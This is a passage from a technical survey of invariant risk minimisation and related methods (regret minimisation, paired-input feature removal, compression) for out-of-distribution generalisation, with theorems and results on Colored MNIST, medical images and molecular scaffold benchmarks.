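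Arjovsky is more hopeful about invariance in this setting. He suspects that large models pick up unstable features mainly because they have more parameters than examples. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example where comparing environments could help. In it, the label is an exact function of a cause with many coordinates, and an effect of the label is ten times larger in one environment than in the other. Learning the function takes many examples, but a few are enough to see that the effect's scale differs between environments. This seems right, but IRMv1 would have to detect the difference before the network memorises the labels. Another option is to compute the penalty on held-out examples, where memorised labels don't help.

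### Finite samples and limited heads

Even if two methods have the same solution with unlimited data, one might need far more examples than the other to find it. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how many examples each method needs. Its Proposition 4 assumes squared loss, covariate shift, and a finite class of |H| predictors that includes the correct one. It also assumes that every input can occur in every environment.

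Let L bound the loss and L′ bound its derivative with respect to the scale w that IRMv1 uses. The goal is to come within ν of the lowest possible risk with probability at least 1 − δ. For ERM, it is enough to have more than

(8L²/ν²) log(2|H|/δ)

examples. For a version of IRM that tolerates a penalty of up to ε, it is enough to exceed the larger of

(8L²/ν²) log(4|H|/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) log(2/δ).

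With L = L′ = 1, ν = ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a million predictors, the formulas give about 14,000 examples for ERM and 14,600 for IRM, a difference of 4%. Tightening the tolerance ε to 0.05 raises IRM's figure to about 23,600. These sample sizes are sufficient but may not be necessary, so they don't prove that the two methods need similar amounts of data. They are consistent with Ahuja and colleagues' conclusion that neither method has a clear advantage under covariate shift.

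ERM and IRM give different answers if the unstable feature is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it. In the linear and polynomial models that Ahuja and colleagues study, ERM stays biased even with unlimited data, while IRM approaches the correct predictor given enough sufficiently varied environments.

Ahuja and colleagues tested these predictions on four versions of Colored MNIST. In the covariate-shift version, the digit determines the label and the colours are initially random. They kept or dropped images so that colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The other versions have the usual 25% label noise. The figures are error rates in the test environment after training on 1,000 or 60,000 images.

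| Version | Source of the link with colour | ERM, 1,000 | IRM, 1,000 | ERM, 60,000 | IRM, 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Selection of images | 47.3% | 42.8% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| Original | Colour depends on the label | 78.0% | 77.1% | 72.0% | 32.8% |
| Confounded | Colour depends on the label noise | 65.2% | 65.6% | 67.6% | 44.9% |
| Hybrid | A mixture of the last two | 65.4% | 67.0% | 59.7% | 32.8% |

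Under covariate shift, which method did better changed as the sample grew, and both did badly with little data. In the other versions, IRM was hardly better than ERM with 5,000 images or fewer, and its advantage appeared at 10,000. A perfect digit rule would be wrong 25% of the time in these versions. In the confounded version, IRM was still only slightly better than guessing.

Ahuja and colleagues chose λ using held-out images from the training environments. This procedure would have selected a poor network in the experiment by Kamath and colleagues. It may have worked for Ahuja and colleagues because every candidate λ was at least 10,000, which excluded anything close to ERM.

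Violating the calibration condition doesn't always matter much in practice. With 2,000 examples from a regression version of the confounded data, IRM and ERM had the same estimation error, 0.07, because ERM's bias was very small.

ERM and IRM can disagree under covariate shift if the model is too simple. Let the label be x², and let x be 1 or 2 in one environment and 2 or 3 in the other. The best straight line is 3x − 2 in the first environment and 5x − 6 in the second. ERM's pooled line, 4x − 3.5, is optimal in neither, so it violates IRM's constraint even though p(y | x) is the same in both. With a quadratic model, ERM and IRM agree. Arjovsky therefore expects invariance to work better with flexible models, and suggests giving up some invariance for accuracy when the model is limited.

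### Agreement and success

ERM and IRM can agree and both be wrong in a new environment, because the calibration condition concerns only the training environments. The pooled optimum is guaranteed to be optimal in a new environment if p(y | x) is the same there as in training and the supports of the whole inputs overlap.

| Case | Do ERM and IRM agree? | In the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift with support overlap | Yes | Both are optimal |
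| Stamped digits, old stamps reused | Yes | Both fail, because p(y given x) has changed |
| Background always matches the animal in training | Yes | Training doesn't determine the answer for a cow on sand |
| Original Colored MNIST | No | IRM does better |

Proposition 4 guarantees success as well as agreement because it assumes that every input can occur in every environment, which rules out stamps. A theorem by Wald and colleagues implicitly makes a similar assumption. It shows that a linear classifier whose features are Gaussian within each class gives unstable features no weight if it is calibrated in more than twice as many environments as there are unstable features, and the environments are sufficiently varied. The similar assumption comes from the Gaussian features, which can take any value in any environment, so nobody can identify the environment from them with certainty.

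Without assumptions like these, calibration in the training environments guarantees calibration only in mixtures of them. Vuong and colleagues note that the additional conditions needed to succeed in other environments are impossible to verify with a limited number of training environments. Even in simple linear problems, generalisation can be impossible if the stable features don't overlap.

Ahuja and colleagues use photographs and sketches of birds to illustrate why overlap matters. Even if phi extracts the right features, the features from photographs and sketches may lie in different regions, and IRM then has no advantage over ERM. If the regions overlap, one can train a separate ERM model on each environment and compare their predictions. Large disagreements would suggest that the models rely on unstable features.

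Covariate shift and lack of overlap are both possible reasons why IRM has not beaten ERM on standard image benchmarks. Under covariate shift with overlap, ERM should work with enough data and a flexible enough model, but without overlap neither method has a guarantee.

### How much inputs reveal about their source

A molecule's environment can always be determined from the molecule itself, because the environment is defined by the scaffold, which a program can compute. Whether an image's environment can be determined from the image has to be tested. Arjovsky discusses "Name That Dataset", a game that Torralba and Efros introduced in 2011, in which players guess which research dataset a picture came from. Both people and trained classifiers could do this easily. Models trained to recognise cars in one dataset also did poorly on others.

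Being able to guess which environment an input came from is not necessarily a problem. Arjovsky imagines one environment with the ordinary MNIST digits and another in which 90% of the digits are nines. Guessing the second environment whenever the digit is a nine would be right about 90% of the time, but a good digit classifier would work in both. The problem is serious when the environment can be identified almost perfectly, because the environments then share almost no inputs.

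The total variation distance between two environments is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If a classifier assigns a fraction p of the images from environment A to A, and a fraction q of the images from environment B to A, this distance is at least p − q.

The chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied barely overlap between hospitals. Their network almost always identified the hospital. If its error rates are representative, the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.9992, so they share at most about 0.08% of their probability. Comparing label rates on identical X-rays from both hospitals would be practically impossible. The network could also recognise the department within Mount Sinai, so treating each hospital as one environment may hide differences within it.

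The more recent comparison of ten pathology models suggests the same, since all ten strongly encode the medical centre. But IRM's exact constraint rules nothing out only if the centres share no feature values at all, and strong encoding doesn't prove that.

Source and label can coincide closely, as in early work on COVID-19. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021) notes that most earlier papers took their negative images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five in Guangzhou. It suggests, without measuring the effect, that such differences between sources may have inflated the reported accuracy. If every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, the source would determine the label. Features that recorded only the source would then be label-preserving, and both ERM and IRM could choose a predictor that had learned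 nothing about the disease.

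## Testing a representation on held-out environments

IRM's constraint rules nothing out when the features reveal the environment, or when a network has memorised its training labels. Jin and colleagues conclude that the constraint is too weak. IRM evaluates a head on environments that helped to train it, but the head has to predict in new ones. They therefore hold out one training environment at a time, fit a head to the others and measure how well it predicts in the one left out.

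### Regret

For a representation phi and a training environment e, let f_e be the head with the lowest risk in e, and let f_−e be the head with the lowest total risk in the other training environments. The regret in e is

regret_e(phi) = R^e(f_−e(phi(x))) − R^e(f_e(phi(x))).

This difference in risk is never negative, because no head on phi has lower risk in e than f_e. Subtracting the risk of f_e distinguishes poor transfer from an environment whose labels are hard to predict. If e has many random labelling errors, they raise the risk of both heads.

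The full objective is to minimise, over phi and a final head f,

sum over e in E_tr of R^e(f(phi(x))) + λ × sum over e in E_tr of regret_e(phi).

The first term is needed because even a constant phi has zero regret if the label is equally common everywhere.

Suppose fog hides every animal's shape in the two cow-and-camel countries, so that only the background is visible. The background matches the animal in 80% of photographs in the first country and 90% in the second. A head fitted in the second country incurs 0.064 extra bits of loss per photograph in the first, and a head fitted in the first incurs 0.053 extra bits in the second. Discarding the background would remove this total regret of 0.117 bits, but it would raise the total training loss from 1.22 bits to 2. Regret minimisation therefore keeps the background unless λ exceeds about 6.7. With a larger λ, it discards a feature that helps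 in both countries, as IRM's exact constraint does.

Training alternates between the heads and phi. At each step, the algorithm picks a random environment e and updates f_e on examples from e and f_−e on examples from the other environments. It then updates phi to lower the loss of f_−e on e and raise the loss of f_e on e. Phi can thus reduce regret either by making the features transfer better or by making them less useful to the head trained on e.

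### One good head or every good head

F_e is the set of heads on phi that are optimal in environment e, and F_−e is the set that are optimal on the other environments pooled. IRM requires at least one head to be in all the sets F_e. The strict form of the regret test requires, for every e, that every head in F_−e also be in F_e.

Jin and colleagues' translation example shows how IRM's test differs from the regret test. With the numbers used earlier, the label depends only on whether x2 is −1 or 1, and x1 is 0 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2. Let phi be the identity map. The rule x2 > 0 makes no errors in either environment, so phi passes IRM's test. But the rule x2 + 2x1 > 0 also makes no errors in environment 1. In environment 2, x2 + 2x1 is either 1 or 3, so this rule classifies every example as positive and is wrong half the time. The identity map therefore fails the regret test.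 A representation that keeps only x2 passes it, because both environments then have the same two feature values with the same labels.

Jin and colleagues compare the constraints in their Proposition 2, but only for two training environments. In that case F_−1 is F_2 and F_−2 is F_1, so the regret test requires the two sets to be identical, while IRM only requires them to overlap. Every representation that passes the regret test therefore passes IRM's test, but the identity map shows that the converse is false.

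The same implication holds for more environments. Suppose that for each environment e, some head belongs to both F_−e and F_e. That head minimises both parts of the total training risk, so the heads that minimise the total are exactly those in both sets. Each of these heads is therefore in F_e for every e, which is IRM's constraint. Conversely, IRM's constraint guarantees that some head belongs to both sets for each e. The regret test is stricter only because it requires every optimal head to transfer, not just one.

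The practical algorithm, however, checks only the head f_−e that training happens to find. In the translation example with balanced labels, a linear head trained by gradient descent from zero weights never puts any weight on x1, so it transfers perfectly and the identity map passes the test after all. Ruan and colleagues, by contrast, define their criterion by the worst head that is optimal in the source environment. When heads are unrestricted, their theorem therefore requires the features to take the same set of values in every environment, because a head can predict anything at a value it was not trained on.

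### The choice of heads and the freedom of phi

Whether a representation passes also depends on which heads are allowed. When the digits carry a stamp that identifies the environment, IRM selects a predictor that follows colour. With unrestricted heads, no label-preserving representation passes the strict regret test in this example, because the two environments share no feature values under such a representation. The digit alone passes, so the regret test gives the answer that IRM was meant to give.

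If phi outputs the log-odds of the label, computed from the digit, the colour and the stamp, and the head can only rescale and shift this number, then the best head in each environment leaves the number unchanged. The regret is therefore zero, and the colour rule passes. Jin and colleagues used two-layer networks as heads for molecules and linear heads for proteins in the later version of their paper. The criterion itself does not determine which kind of head is right.

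A second weakness is that phi learns from all the training environments, and only the head is fitted without the held-out one. In the translation example, let phi output 1 if x2 + 0.5x1 > 0 and 0 otherwise. This feature equals the label in both training environments, so any head that is optimal in one is optimal in the other, and the regret is zero. At x1 = 10, however, the feature is 1 for every example. A phi that memorised all the training labels would have zero regret for the same reason. The regret test therefore protects against overly flexible heads better than against an overly flexible phi.

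Training may not find such a phi, though. In the first version of *Domain Extrapolation via Regret Minimization* (2020), Jin and colleagues tested this on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. They rotated the first training environment by 20 degrees to make the second, and by 60 degrees to make the test environment.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM | IRM | Regret minimisation |
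|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies of the 20-degree environment | 69.6% | 70.9% | 77.4% |
| A 40-degree rotation | 67.6% | 74.7% | 84.6% |

Once the regularisation was weak enough for every model to fit the training data perfectly, the test accuracy of invariant risk minimisation (IRM) fell to about that of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), while regret minimisation stayed near 80%. This is good evidence that IRM and regret minimisation behave differently after training error reaches zero, at least in a small problem where the test rotation continues the training rotation.

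Xu and Jaakkola (2021), in *Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors*, fit a separate head to each environment and measure its risk in the other environment where it performs worst. They call the sum of these risks the transfer risk. Unlike regret, it doesn't subtract the risk of the best head for the test environment, so one very noisy environment can dominate the sum.

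Xu and Jaakkola prove that a classifier can have a nearly optimal IRMv1 loss and still have a high transfer risk. They adapt the construction in which phi hides the unstable features inside balls around the training environments. Their version leaves one environment without a ball, so a head fitted there relies on features that mislead it elsewhere. On ten-class digits whose colours were correlated with the class in training but not in testing, their method reached 78% accuracy, against 57% for both ERM and IRMv1. It beat ERM by about three percentage points on two standard image benchmarks.

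### Scaffolds as environments

Molecules are a harder case, because most scaffolds in the toxicity task occur in only one molecule. If e contains a single molecule, f_e can fit it perfectly, so the regret equals the loss of f_−e on that molecule. Summing over such environments gives an ordinary leave-one-out error. This error penalises any difference between molecules that hurts prediction, whether or not the scaffold is responsible.

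*Adaptive Invariance for Molecule Property Prediction* (2020) describes a similar problem for IRM and replaces the many environments with two, which it constructs during training to highlight the variation that predictors should ignore. Jin and colleagues also use two coarse environments, but they fix them in advance, for example by molecular weight. They then restore some of the finer variation in three steps:

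1. Train a classifier to identify the scaffold from phi(x).
2. Move phi(x) a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, so that the features say less about the scaffold.
3. Treat the moved features, with their original labels, as another held-out environment, and add its regret to the objective.

The head f_−e never trains on the moved features. If it relies on details of the scaffold, it will do worse on those features than a head fitted to them, and the objective will push phi away from features that cause this gap. Phi is also trained to improve the scaffold classifier, because otherwise the direction of the step might have little to do with scaffolds. Removing this part of the training made the results worse.

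### Results on molecules and proteins

The first version of the paper reports tests on three molecular datasets, using molecules with a weight below 400 for training and those above 500 for testing. BACE concerns inhibitors of an enzyme, and BBBP concerns passage through the blood–brain barrier. A fourth test used about 10,700 molecules from two sources of COVID-19 antiviral data for training and a third source for testing. The protein task was to predict how a protein folds when the training set contained no members of its superfamily, a group with shared ancestry. The table gives accuracy for proteins and AUC for the other tasks.

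| Task | ERM | IRM | Regret | Regret with moved features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tox21, toxicity | 0.654 | 0.662 | 0.667 | 0.672 |
| BACE | 0.514 | 0.518 | 0.532 | 0.590 |
| BBBP | 0.767 | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.813 |
| COVID-19 | 0.366 | 0.402 | 0.653 | 0.654 |
| Protein folds | 24.9% | 26.7% | 27.3% | 27.4% |

Plain regret minimisation beats IRM by at most 0.014 on the first three tasks, which is within the variation between training runs. On BACE and BBBP, most of the improvement comes from the moved features. The COVID-19 gain is large, and holding out one environment closely matches the real test there because the two coarse environments were the two data sources. But the test set had only 50 compounds. The protein test set had 718 proteins, so the gap between IRM and the best method is about five proteins.

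The results in the later version of the paper similarly support the scaffold extension more than regret minimisation alone. On the molecular classification datasets, Jin and colleagues found that plain regret minimisation stayed within one standard deviation of the baselines. The method with moved features reached an AUC of 0.735 on HIV data, against 0.644 for the baseline.

The later version also includes QM9, a collection of small molecules with computed quantum properties. The models learned from molecules with up to seven non-hydrogen atoms and predicted the properties of molecules with nine. IRM did not improve on ERM for most properties. This would be expected if the model can tell from a molecule which training environment it came from, though the difference in size between training and test molecules could also have caused it.

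### What later molecular work found

IRM also does badly in later benchmarks that use scaffolds as environments. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, includes a molecular task with 44,930 training scaffolds, averaging 7.8 molecules each. Each of the 43,793 test scaffolds occurs in only one molecule. Average precision, a score suited to rare positive labels, was 27.2% for ERM, 15.6% for IRM and 22.4% for group DRO, which gives the most weight to the groups with the highest loss.

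IRM scored only 15.9% on the training data, where ERM scored 36.1%. So IRM didn't collapse to ERM here, although theory predicts that it would with unlimited data. Its penalty kept the model from fitting the training data well, probably because a gradient estimated from a few molecules is mostly noise.

*DrugOOD* (2022) reports the same pattern for predicting how strongly drugs bind to their targets. ERM's AUC fell from 87.15% on familiar scaffolds to 69.54% on new ones, but it still did better than IRM and Group DRO in almost every comparison. In *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025), IRM's error on new scaffolds was 0.231 under covariate shift, compared with 0.166 for ERM. Under concept shift, their errors were practically equal.

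Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select Source Domains*, question whether scaffolds are the right thing to hold out, since a molecule with a new scaffold may still share local substructures with the training molecules. They grouped QM9 scaffolds into clusters with similar physical and chemical properties and held out whole clusters. Errors were on average 5.9 times as large as under an ordinary scaffold split.

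Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, held out the scaffolds that were rarest and most remote in physical and chemical properties. Across six drug-related tasks, error was a median of 87% higher than on a matched scaffold split. When predicting whether molecules cross the blood–brain barrier, a simple network's AUC fell from 0.879 to 0.409, worse than guessing. More remote molecules were less likely to cross, but the network predicted the opposite. A graph network reached an AUC of 0.659 on the same molecules. Four penalties meant to improve robustness changed the average error by less than 0.4%, and all the intervals included zero.

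These findings matter for regret minimisation because it can only simulate shifts that exist between the training environments. If the held-out scaffolds resemble the other training scaffolds, a low regret is little evidence of how well the representation will work on very different ones. Lin and colleagues also simulate a shift, but tailor it to the target. They find labelled training scaffolds that resemble the new ones, use them as stand-in targets, and learn which training data help most on them. This lowered the error by an average of 6.2% compared with ordinary supervised training, but the method needs the structures of the new molecules in advance.

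WILDS, DrugOOD, and Zheng and colleagues did not test regret minimisation itself, so most of the evidence for it on molecules still comes from Jin and colleagues.

### Pairs that share what matters

Regret minimisation merges inputs indirectly, by penalising features that don't transfer. A more direct way is to supply pairs of inputs that share whatever determines the label and differ in something that should not matter, such as the same bird on land and on water. Bai, Currie and colleagues, in *GRIT* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026), use such pairs to correct the features of a frozen pretrained network:

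1. Subtract the features of one member of each pair from those of the other.
2. Find the r directions in which these differences are largest on average.
3. Remove those directions from all the features, then fit a head as usual.

In the translation example, one pair is enough for the method to remove x1, because the points (0, 1) and (1, 1) differ by (1, 0). Every head on what remains therefore also works at x1 = 10. The environments alone could not guarantee this, because phi could still compute a rule that mixed x1 with x2.

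But the pair has to be accurate. If the second point were (1, 0.8), the method would remove the direction (1, −0.2) and keep the feature x2 + 0.2x1. Classifying examples as positive when this feature is positive produces no errors in training, but at x1 = 10 the feature is 1 or 3, so every example is classified as positive. Using more pairs helps average out inaccuracies in individual pairs. Bai and colleagues prove that, with enough pairs, the part of their risk bound due to noisy pairs shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs. They assume that the stable information lies in a linear subspace of the features, and that the noise is random and equally strong in all directions. The bound also depends on how clearly the pairs show the weakest unstable direction.

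Bai and colleagues used 256 pairs of images showing the same digit in both colours to raise accuracy on a version of Colored MNIST from 17.0% with ERM to 67.9%. A more common way to use such pairs, penalising differences between the predictions for each pair, gave 57.2%. On Waterbirds, 240 pairs raised worst-group accuracy from 52.7% to 70.1%. They constructed the pairs knowing which feature was unstable, and chose settings using held-out colour environments or group labels, so these results relied on much more information than ERM usually gets.

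The pairs must also cover every kind of variation that matters. In UrbanCars, a dataset where both the background and a nearby object are linked to the type of car, Bai and colleagues divided 256 pairs between the two unstable features:

| Pairs that change the background | Pairs that change the object | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None (ERM) | 20.4% |
| 256 | 0 | 56.7% |
| 0 | 256 | 43.8% |
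| 128 | 128 | 71.9% |

Using only background pairs made the model more easily misled by the object. When the object was misleading but the background was not, accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 76.0% for ERM, presumably because the head relied more on the object once the background was removed.

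## Whether the stable features determine the label, and when compression helps

Pairs of images can show which features to remove, but someone has to supply the pairs. Compression doesn't require them. It trains phi to keep as little information as possible without losing accuracy, in the hope that phi will drop features that aren't needed for accuracy. Ahuja and colleagues (2021) found that how much compression helps depends on how much of the information about the label is in the stable features.

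### Fully and partly informative stable features

Stable features are fully informative if, once they are known, the rest of the input gives no more information about the label in any environment in E_all. They are partly informative if the rest of the input does give more information in at least one environment.

Features can be fully informative without determining the label exactly. If annotators everywhere mislabel a random tenth of the photographs, shape no longer determines the label, but it is still fully informative because the background carries no information about which labels are wrong. With two classes, fully informative stable features are also label-preserving in the strict sense, and they remain so in new environments.

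Ahuja and colleagues count most images labelled by people as cases where the stable features determine the label. An annotator who sees a handwritten 7 labels it 7, whatever its colour. There are exceptions, such as a blurred animal that the annotator has to guess from the background.

IRM's best-known successes are on problems where the stable features only partly determine the label. In the original Colored MNIST, the labels are randomly flipped and colour is then assigned based on the flipped labels, so colour carries information about the flips that the digit does not. Such an unstable feature lowers the training loss by an amount that varies between environments, and IRM's constraint can detect this variation. If the stable features fully determine the label, the unstable ones add no information, so the constraint has no such variation to detect. This is the case in the covariate-shift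 version of Colored MNIST, where IRM had no clear advantage over ERM, and in the cow example that originally motivated IRM.

### Many perfect rules for two bits

Ahuja and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-bit example based on one from Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. Put in terms of cows and camels, the shape s is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background b is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The label equals s. The background equals s with probability p and −s otherwise, where p is greater than one half and differs between environments.

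A linear rule answers "cow" if w_s × s + w_b × b is positive. There are four kinds of photograph:

| Photograph | Score | Correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | w_s + w_b | w_s + w_b > 0 |
| Cow on sand | w_s − w_b | w_s > w_b |
| Camel on sand | −w_s − w_b | w_s + w_b > 0 |
| Camel on grass | −w_s + w_b | w_s > w_b |

The rule is right on all four exactly when w_s is greater than the absolute value of w_b. The weights (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.9) all qualify.

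Each of these rules also passes IRM's test under zero-one loss. If phi returns both s and b, a head with zero error in every training environment is optimal in each of them, because no head can have a lower error. The condition on the weights doesn't involve p, so even infinitely many training environments wouldn't rule out any of these heads.

The rules can disagree if b measures greenness on a continuous scale and a new environment has values of b not seen in training. The rule with weights (1, 0.5) gives a cow the score 1 + 0.5b, which is negative when b is below −2. A rule with weights (w_s, w_b) can fail when the size of b exceeds w_s divided by the size of w_b, so only a rule with w_b = 0 works for every value of b. If b stays at −1 or 1, all the rules keep working, including those that use the background.

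Zero-one loss requires only that w_s × s + w_b × b have the same sign as the label, so more than one choice of weights gives zero loss. Squared loss would remove this freedom, because it is zero only if the sum equals the label on all four kinds of photograph, which requires w_s = 1 and w_b = 0.

### When no algorithm can succeed

Ahuja and colleagues extend the example to a linear model with many features. The label depends on which side of a flat boundary the stable features lie on, and independent noise then flips it with a fixed probability q below one half. The input is an invertible linear mixture of the stable and unstable features.

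Their Theorem 2 covers the case where the stable features themselves take new values. If these features are bounded in training and keep some distance from the boundary, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of q in every new environment.

To see why, take two stable measurements of an animal, z1 and z2. In training, let z1 lie between 1 and 2 for cows and between −2 and −1 for camels, while z2 lies between −1 and 1 for both. Consider two possible rules for the true label:

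- cow if z1 + 0.2 z2 > 0
- cow if z1 + 0.5 z2 > 0

The two rules agree on every training animal but disagree on an animal with z1 = 1 and z2 = −4, for which the sums are 0.2 and −1. An algorithm receives the same training data whichever rule is true, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. In an environment made up entirely of such animals, its error would be 1 − q.

The proof uses the same idea. If every training example is at least a distance c from the boundary and at most a distance M from the origin, adding any vector of length up to c/(2M) to the boundary's unit weight vector keeps every example on the correct side. Infinitely many boundaries therefore fit the data equally well.

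Linear regression avoids this problem because a continuous label gives more information than which side of a boundary an example is on. If the labels were the values of z1 + 0.2 z2 or z1 + 0.5 z2, a single noiseless example with z2 = 1 would distinguish the two rules. This is why the original IRM guarantee could hold for any values of the stable features in new environments.

The theorem rules out a guarantee over all new environments, but a particular one may be harmless. If cows in a new country have z1 between 10 and 20 and camels between −20 and −10, with z2 still between −1 and 1, every linear rule that is perfect in training is still perfect there. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) therefore replaces support overlap with a weaker condition. Every linear classifier that is optimal on the stable features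 in training must also be optimal on them in the new environment. This resembles the strict regret test, but it applies to an environment that supplied no data, so nobody can check it in advance.

### Overlap of the unstable features

Theorem 3 assumes that the stable features do overlap and gives a condition on the unstable ones. Ahuja and colleagues show that if every combination of stable and unstable values in a new environment also occurred in training, both ERM and IRM succeed. Any solution must agree with the true boundary throughout the training support, which then includes every new input. Some solutions give weight to unstable features, but this does no harm.

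ERM and IRM both fail if the unstable features can take new values. The true boundary leaves a gap of c in training, so a rule can put a little weight on the unstable features without changing any training decision. If the size of these features in training is at most B, the weight vector on them can have any length up to c/(2B). The resulting rule has the lowest possible error in every training environment, so it solves both the ERM and IRM optimisation problems. But a large enough value of an unstable feature in a new environment will reverse the rule's decision.

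"Fail" here means that the set of solutions includes bad ones. Training might still find a good one, so in practice the result depends on which of the equally accurate rules it reaches.

### Why training uses the background in easy tasks

In the two-bit example, gradient descent eventually finds the right rule, because w_s = 1 and w_b = 0 are the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore ask why classifiers rely on backgrounds so often in practice, even when shape is enough to predict the label.

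They restrict attention to tasks that ought to be easy. Each restriction removes a different explanation for failure:

- the stable features determine the label
- the stable features have the same distribution in every environment
- among examples with the same label, the stable and unstable features are independent
- the unstable feature takes only two values in training
- the input presents the stable and unstable features separately, without mixing them

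One such task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Nagarajan and colleagues turned each digit into enough random features for a linear rule to classify every training example correctly, then added one coordinate for colour. In the test environment, colour always indicated the wrong class. Test accuracy fell steadily as the share of training examples whose colour matched their label rose from 50% to 100%.

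They trace such failures to two properties of the training data. One, which they call geometric skew, arises because separating more examples by their stable features takes larger weights. Li, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe the resulting shortcut in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*. A rule can use colour for the typical examples, so it needs only enough weight on the digit to correct the few exceptions. This keeps the weights smaller, as memorising the exceptions did in the experiment by Puli and colleagues. The two-bit example has no geometric skew because shape takes only two values, however many photographs there are.

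The other property, statistical skew, slows training when exceptions are rare. It affects even the two-bit example. With exponential loss, both weights starting at zero and very small steps, the ratio of the background weight to the shape weight after training time t is

w_b / w_s = ln[ (1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t) ] / ln[ (1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t) ].

If p is 0.5, the ratio is zero at every t. If p is 0.9, it is 0.38 at t = 20, 0.17 at t = 1,000 and still 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. A rule with a ratio of 0.17 fails when the background value is about six times as large as in training.

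Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that the linear classifiers they study do not rely on the unstable feature in easy tasks with neither skew. Unlike simplicity bias, the skews don't require the unstable feature to be simpler than the stable one.

### Choosing the representation with the least entropy

The information bottleneck principle is to compress the input as much as possible while keeping what is relevant to the label. The usual measure of how much of the input phi keeps is I(X; phi(X)). If phi is deterministic, this equals the entropy H(phi(X)), so the principle amounts to choosing the lowest-entropy representation among those that predict equally well.

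In the two-bit example with a 90% match, this picks out shape:

| What phi keeps | Entropy | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 1.47 bits | 0% |
| Shape | 1 bit | 0% |
| Background | 1 bit | 10% |

This works only because there are exceptions. With a 100% match, shape and background would tie, as noted earlier.

Ahuja and colleagues combine compression with IRM:

minimise over phi and w: the sum over e in E_tr of H^e(w(phi(x)))

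subject to: the average training risk is at most r, and for every e in E_tr, no other head on phi has lower risk in e than w.

H^e is the entropy in environment e of the head's score, before a threshold turns it into a yes-or-no answer. The score s + 0.5b takes four values and has 1.47 bits of entropy, while s alone takes two values and has 1 bit. The limit r prevents the method from compressing everything into a constant. Without the condition on the head, the method is ERM with compression.

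The practical version adds γ × Var(phi) to the IRMv1 objective, where phi again outputs the prediction. It penalises variance instead of entropy because variance is easier to optimise and sets an upper limit on entropy. A Gaussian has the greatest entropy of any continuous distribution with a given variance, so reducing the variance lowers that limit.

In the two-bit example the variance penalty also speeds up training. The margin is m = w_s + w_b on typical photographs and n = w_s − w_b on exceptions. With exponential loss and equally common labels, the ERM objective with the penalty is

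p (e^(−m) + γm²) + (1 − p) (e^(−n) + γn²).

Both brackets have the same form, so the same margin minimises each. The two margins therefore become equal, which means w_b = 0. With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.58, the background weight is less than 0.1% of the shape weight by t = 20, compared with 38% for ordinary ERM. Puli and colleagues reached a similar remedy differently, by changing the loss to make all margins equal.

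### What compression and invariance each contribute

Theorem 4 compares the methods in two linear problems:

| Problem | ERM | IRM | ERM with compression | IRM with compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, fully informative stable features | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Regression, partly informative stable features | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

For classification, Ahuja and colleagues keep the earlier assumptions about the stable features, including overlap. They also assume that in training, each unstable feature is a linear function of the stable features plus independent, bounded noise with mean zero. In new environments, the unstable features may take any values.

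The proof shows why compression removes the unstable features. Any score that uses them is the sum of a part that depends on the stable features and a part that depends on the noise. The noise takes both signs, so if the decision is correct for every value of the noise, it is also correct without the noise. Dropping the noise also lowers the entropy, because adding independent noise always raises it here. A solution therefore can't use the unstable features.

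The regression part of the theorem relies on the original IRM guarantee. It needs more than 2d sufficiently varied environments, where d is the number of input coordinates, and a risk limit low enough to exclude a predictor that always outputs zero. Compression neither helps nor hurts in this case.

Compression alone is enough in the two-bit example. For a case that needs invariance, let x1 and x2 be independent fair bits, and let the label be 1 if exactly one of them is 1, then flip a quarter of the labels. A third bit, u, matches the final label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. Predicting from x1 and x2 takes two bits and is right 75% of the time, while u takes one bit and is more accurate, so ERM with compression selects u. IRM excludes u because its relation to the label varies between environments. A phi that combined x1 and x2 into a single bit would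 be as compact as u but less accurate, so ERM with compression would still select u.

A problem can require both IRM's constraint and compression if it combines the two kinds of unstable feature. In one example, a digit determines the label, but a quarter of the labels are then flipped. The image's border usually matches the digit, and its colour matches the final label at a rate that varies between environments. IRM excludes the colour but allows a rule that gives some weight to the border, because the border adds no information about the label beyond the digit. Such a rule can fail when a new environment has new kinds of border. Compression removes the border, but without IRM's constraint the method would use the colour to lower its training loss, so only the combined method relies on the digit alone.

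Ahuja and colleagues recommend the combination when nobody knows whether the stable features are fully informative. Their theorem supports this advice, but their experiments are less clear.

### How compression performed in tests

The numerical cow test that Aubin and colleagues built is a case of fully informative stable features. In their own experiments IRMv1 erred on 43%, 50% and 42% of the examples in the three environments, which is what a rule using only the background would score. Ahuja and colleagues added compression and obtained these average error rates:

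| Cow test | ERM | IRM | ERM with compression | IRM with compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three environments | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Three environments, features mixed together | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Six environments | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
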